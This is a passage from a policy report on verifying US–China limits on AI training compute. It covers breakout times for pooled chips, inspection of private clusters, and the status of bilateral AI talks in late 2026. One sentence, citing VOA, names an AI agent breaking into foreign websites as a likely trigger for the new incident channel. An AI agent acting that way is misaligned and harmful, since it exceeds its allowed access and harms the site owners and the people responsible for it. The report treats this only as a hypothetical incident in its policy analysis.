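American negotiators would also know whom to hold responsible. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes training that one organization coordinates across many sites from training by independent contributors with no coordinator. A national project would have a coordinator no matter how many sites it used. If its director broke the rules, Beijing couldn't easily blame a private company it had failed to supervise.

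But the same campus would put Beijing about a month from completing a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If twenty companies held those chips separately, a government that left the agreement would first have to take the chips from their users, connect the sites and adapt the software. That might take a year or more, and customers who lost service would notice. A working project would already have the engineers, software and chips in place. If the government broke the agreement openly, inspectors would know on the day they were expelled, but diplomats would have only about a month to respond.

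The effect on international limits therefore depends heavily on the form of pooling. A central site that inspectors can enter reduces the risk of secret training but makes an open breakout faster. Splitting a workload across existing data centers would be worse for verification, because Beijing would gain most of the same readiness for a breakout and inspectors would still have to watch many sites. Shared scheduling is the least worrying form. Its records of who ran which job could help inspectors if Beijing let them see the originals.

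An agreement could also allow a pooled project with restrictions. For example, the project could keep most of its chips switched off under seal, or use slow connections that inspectors check regularly. Removing these restrictions would be slow and visible. Beijing would have little reason to accept such terms unless American developers accepted them too.

### The same test for American companies

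The largest American developers wouldn't have to pool their chips to pass the same thresholds. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 days. If it has 7 million at the end of 2026, it could complete the same run in five days. From Beijing's point of view, a single American company is therefore closer to breaking out than a Chinese project with half the country's chips.

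A limit on the compute at each site wouldn't work in the United States either, since OpenAI and Google have already trained models across several data centers. It would have to apply to every group of sites that could work on one model. A limit on companies would have to count the chips they use as well as those they own, because OpenAI rents most of its compute.

Verification would be easier in some respects, since investigators know who owns most large American clusters and can read their building permits. But the sites belong to private companies, which would have to admit foreign inspectors or trust an intermediary. According to the draft treaty, there is plenty of precedent for continuous government monitoring of private commercial facilities, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance. American AI companies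 would still worry about Chinese inspectors learning how their clusters work, and the people running a pooled Chinese project would have the same concern about American inspectors.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have not publicly discussed a limit on compute. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first dialogue took place in September, as part of the regular trade talks. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments said they had agreed to hold further exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which schedule the next exchange "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

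A limited search up to early December found no report that this exchange had taken place or that either government had canceled it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in November that the two countries were setting up the incident channel and expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

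VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives an AI agent breaking into foreign websites as a likely trigger for using the channel, which still needs rules. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Those reporting systems could be a modest first step toward verification, but they would cover accidents and attacks, and a well-run secret training project might never cause an incident.

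Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next day Trump said that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable.

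Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and his government tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Those restrictions already work as a one-sided limit on China's total compute. Beijing would probably want Washington to relax them in return for letting inspectors count China's chips, while American officials would want the count done before they relaxed anything.

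The two presidents could next discuss this at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can bear for now.
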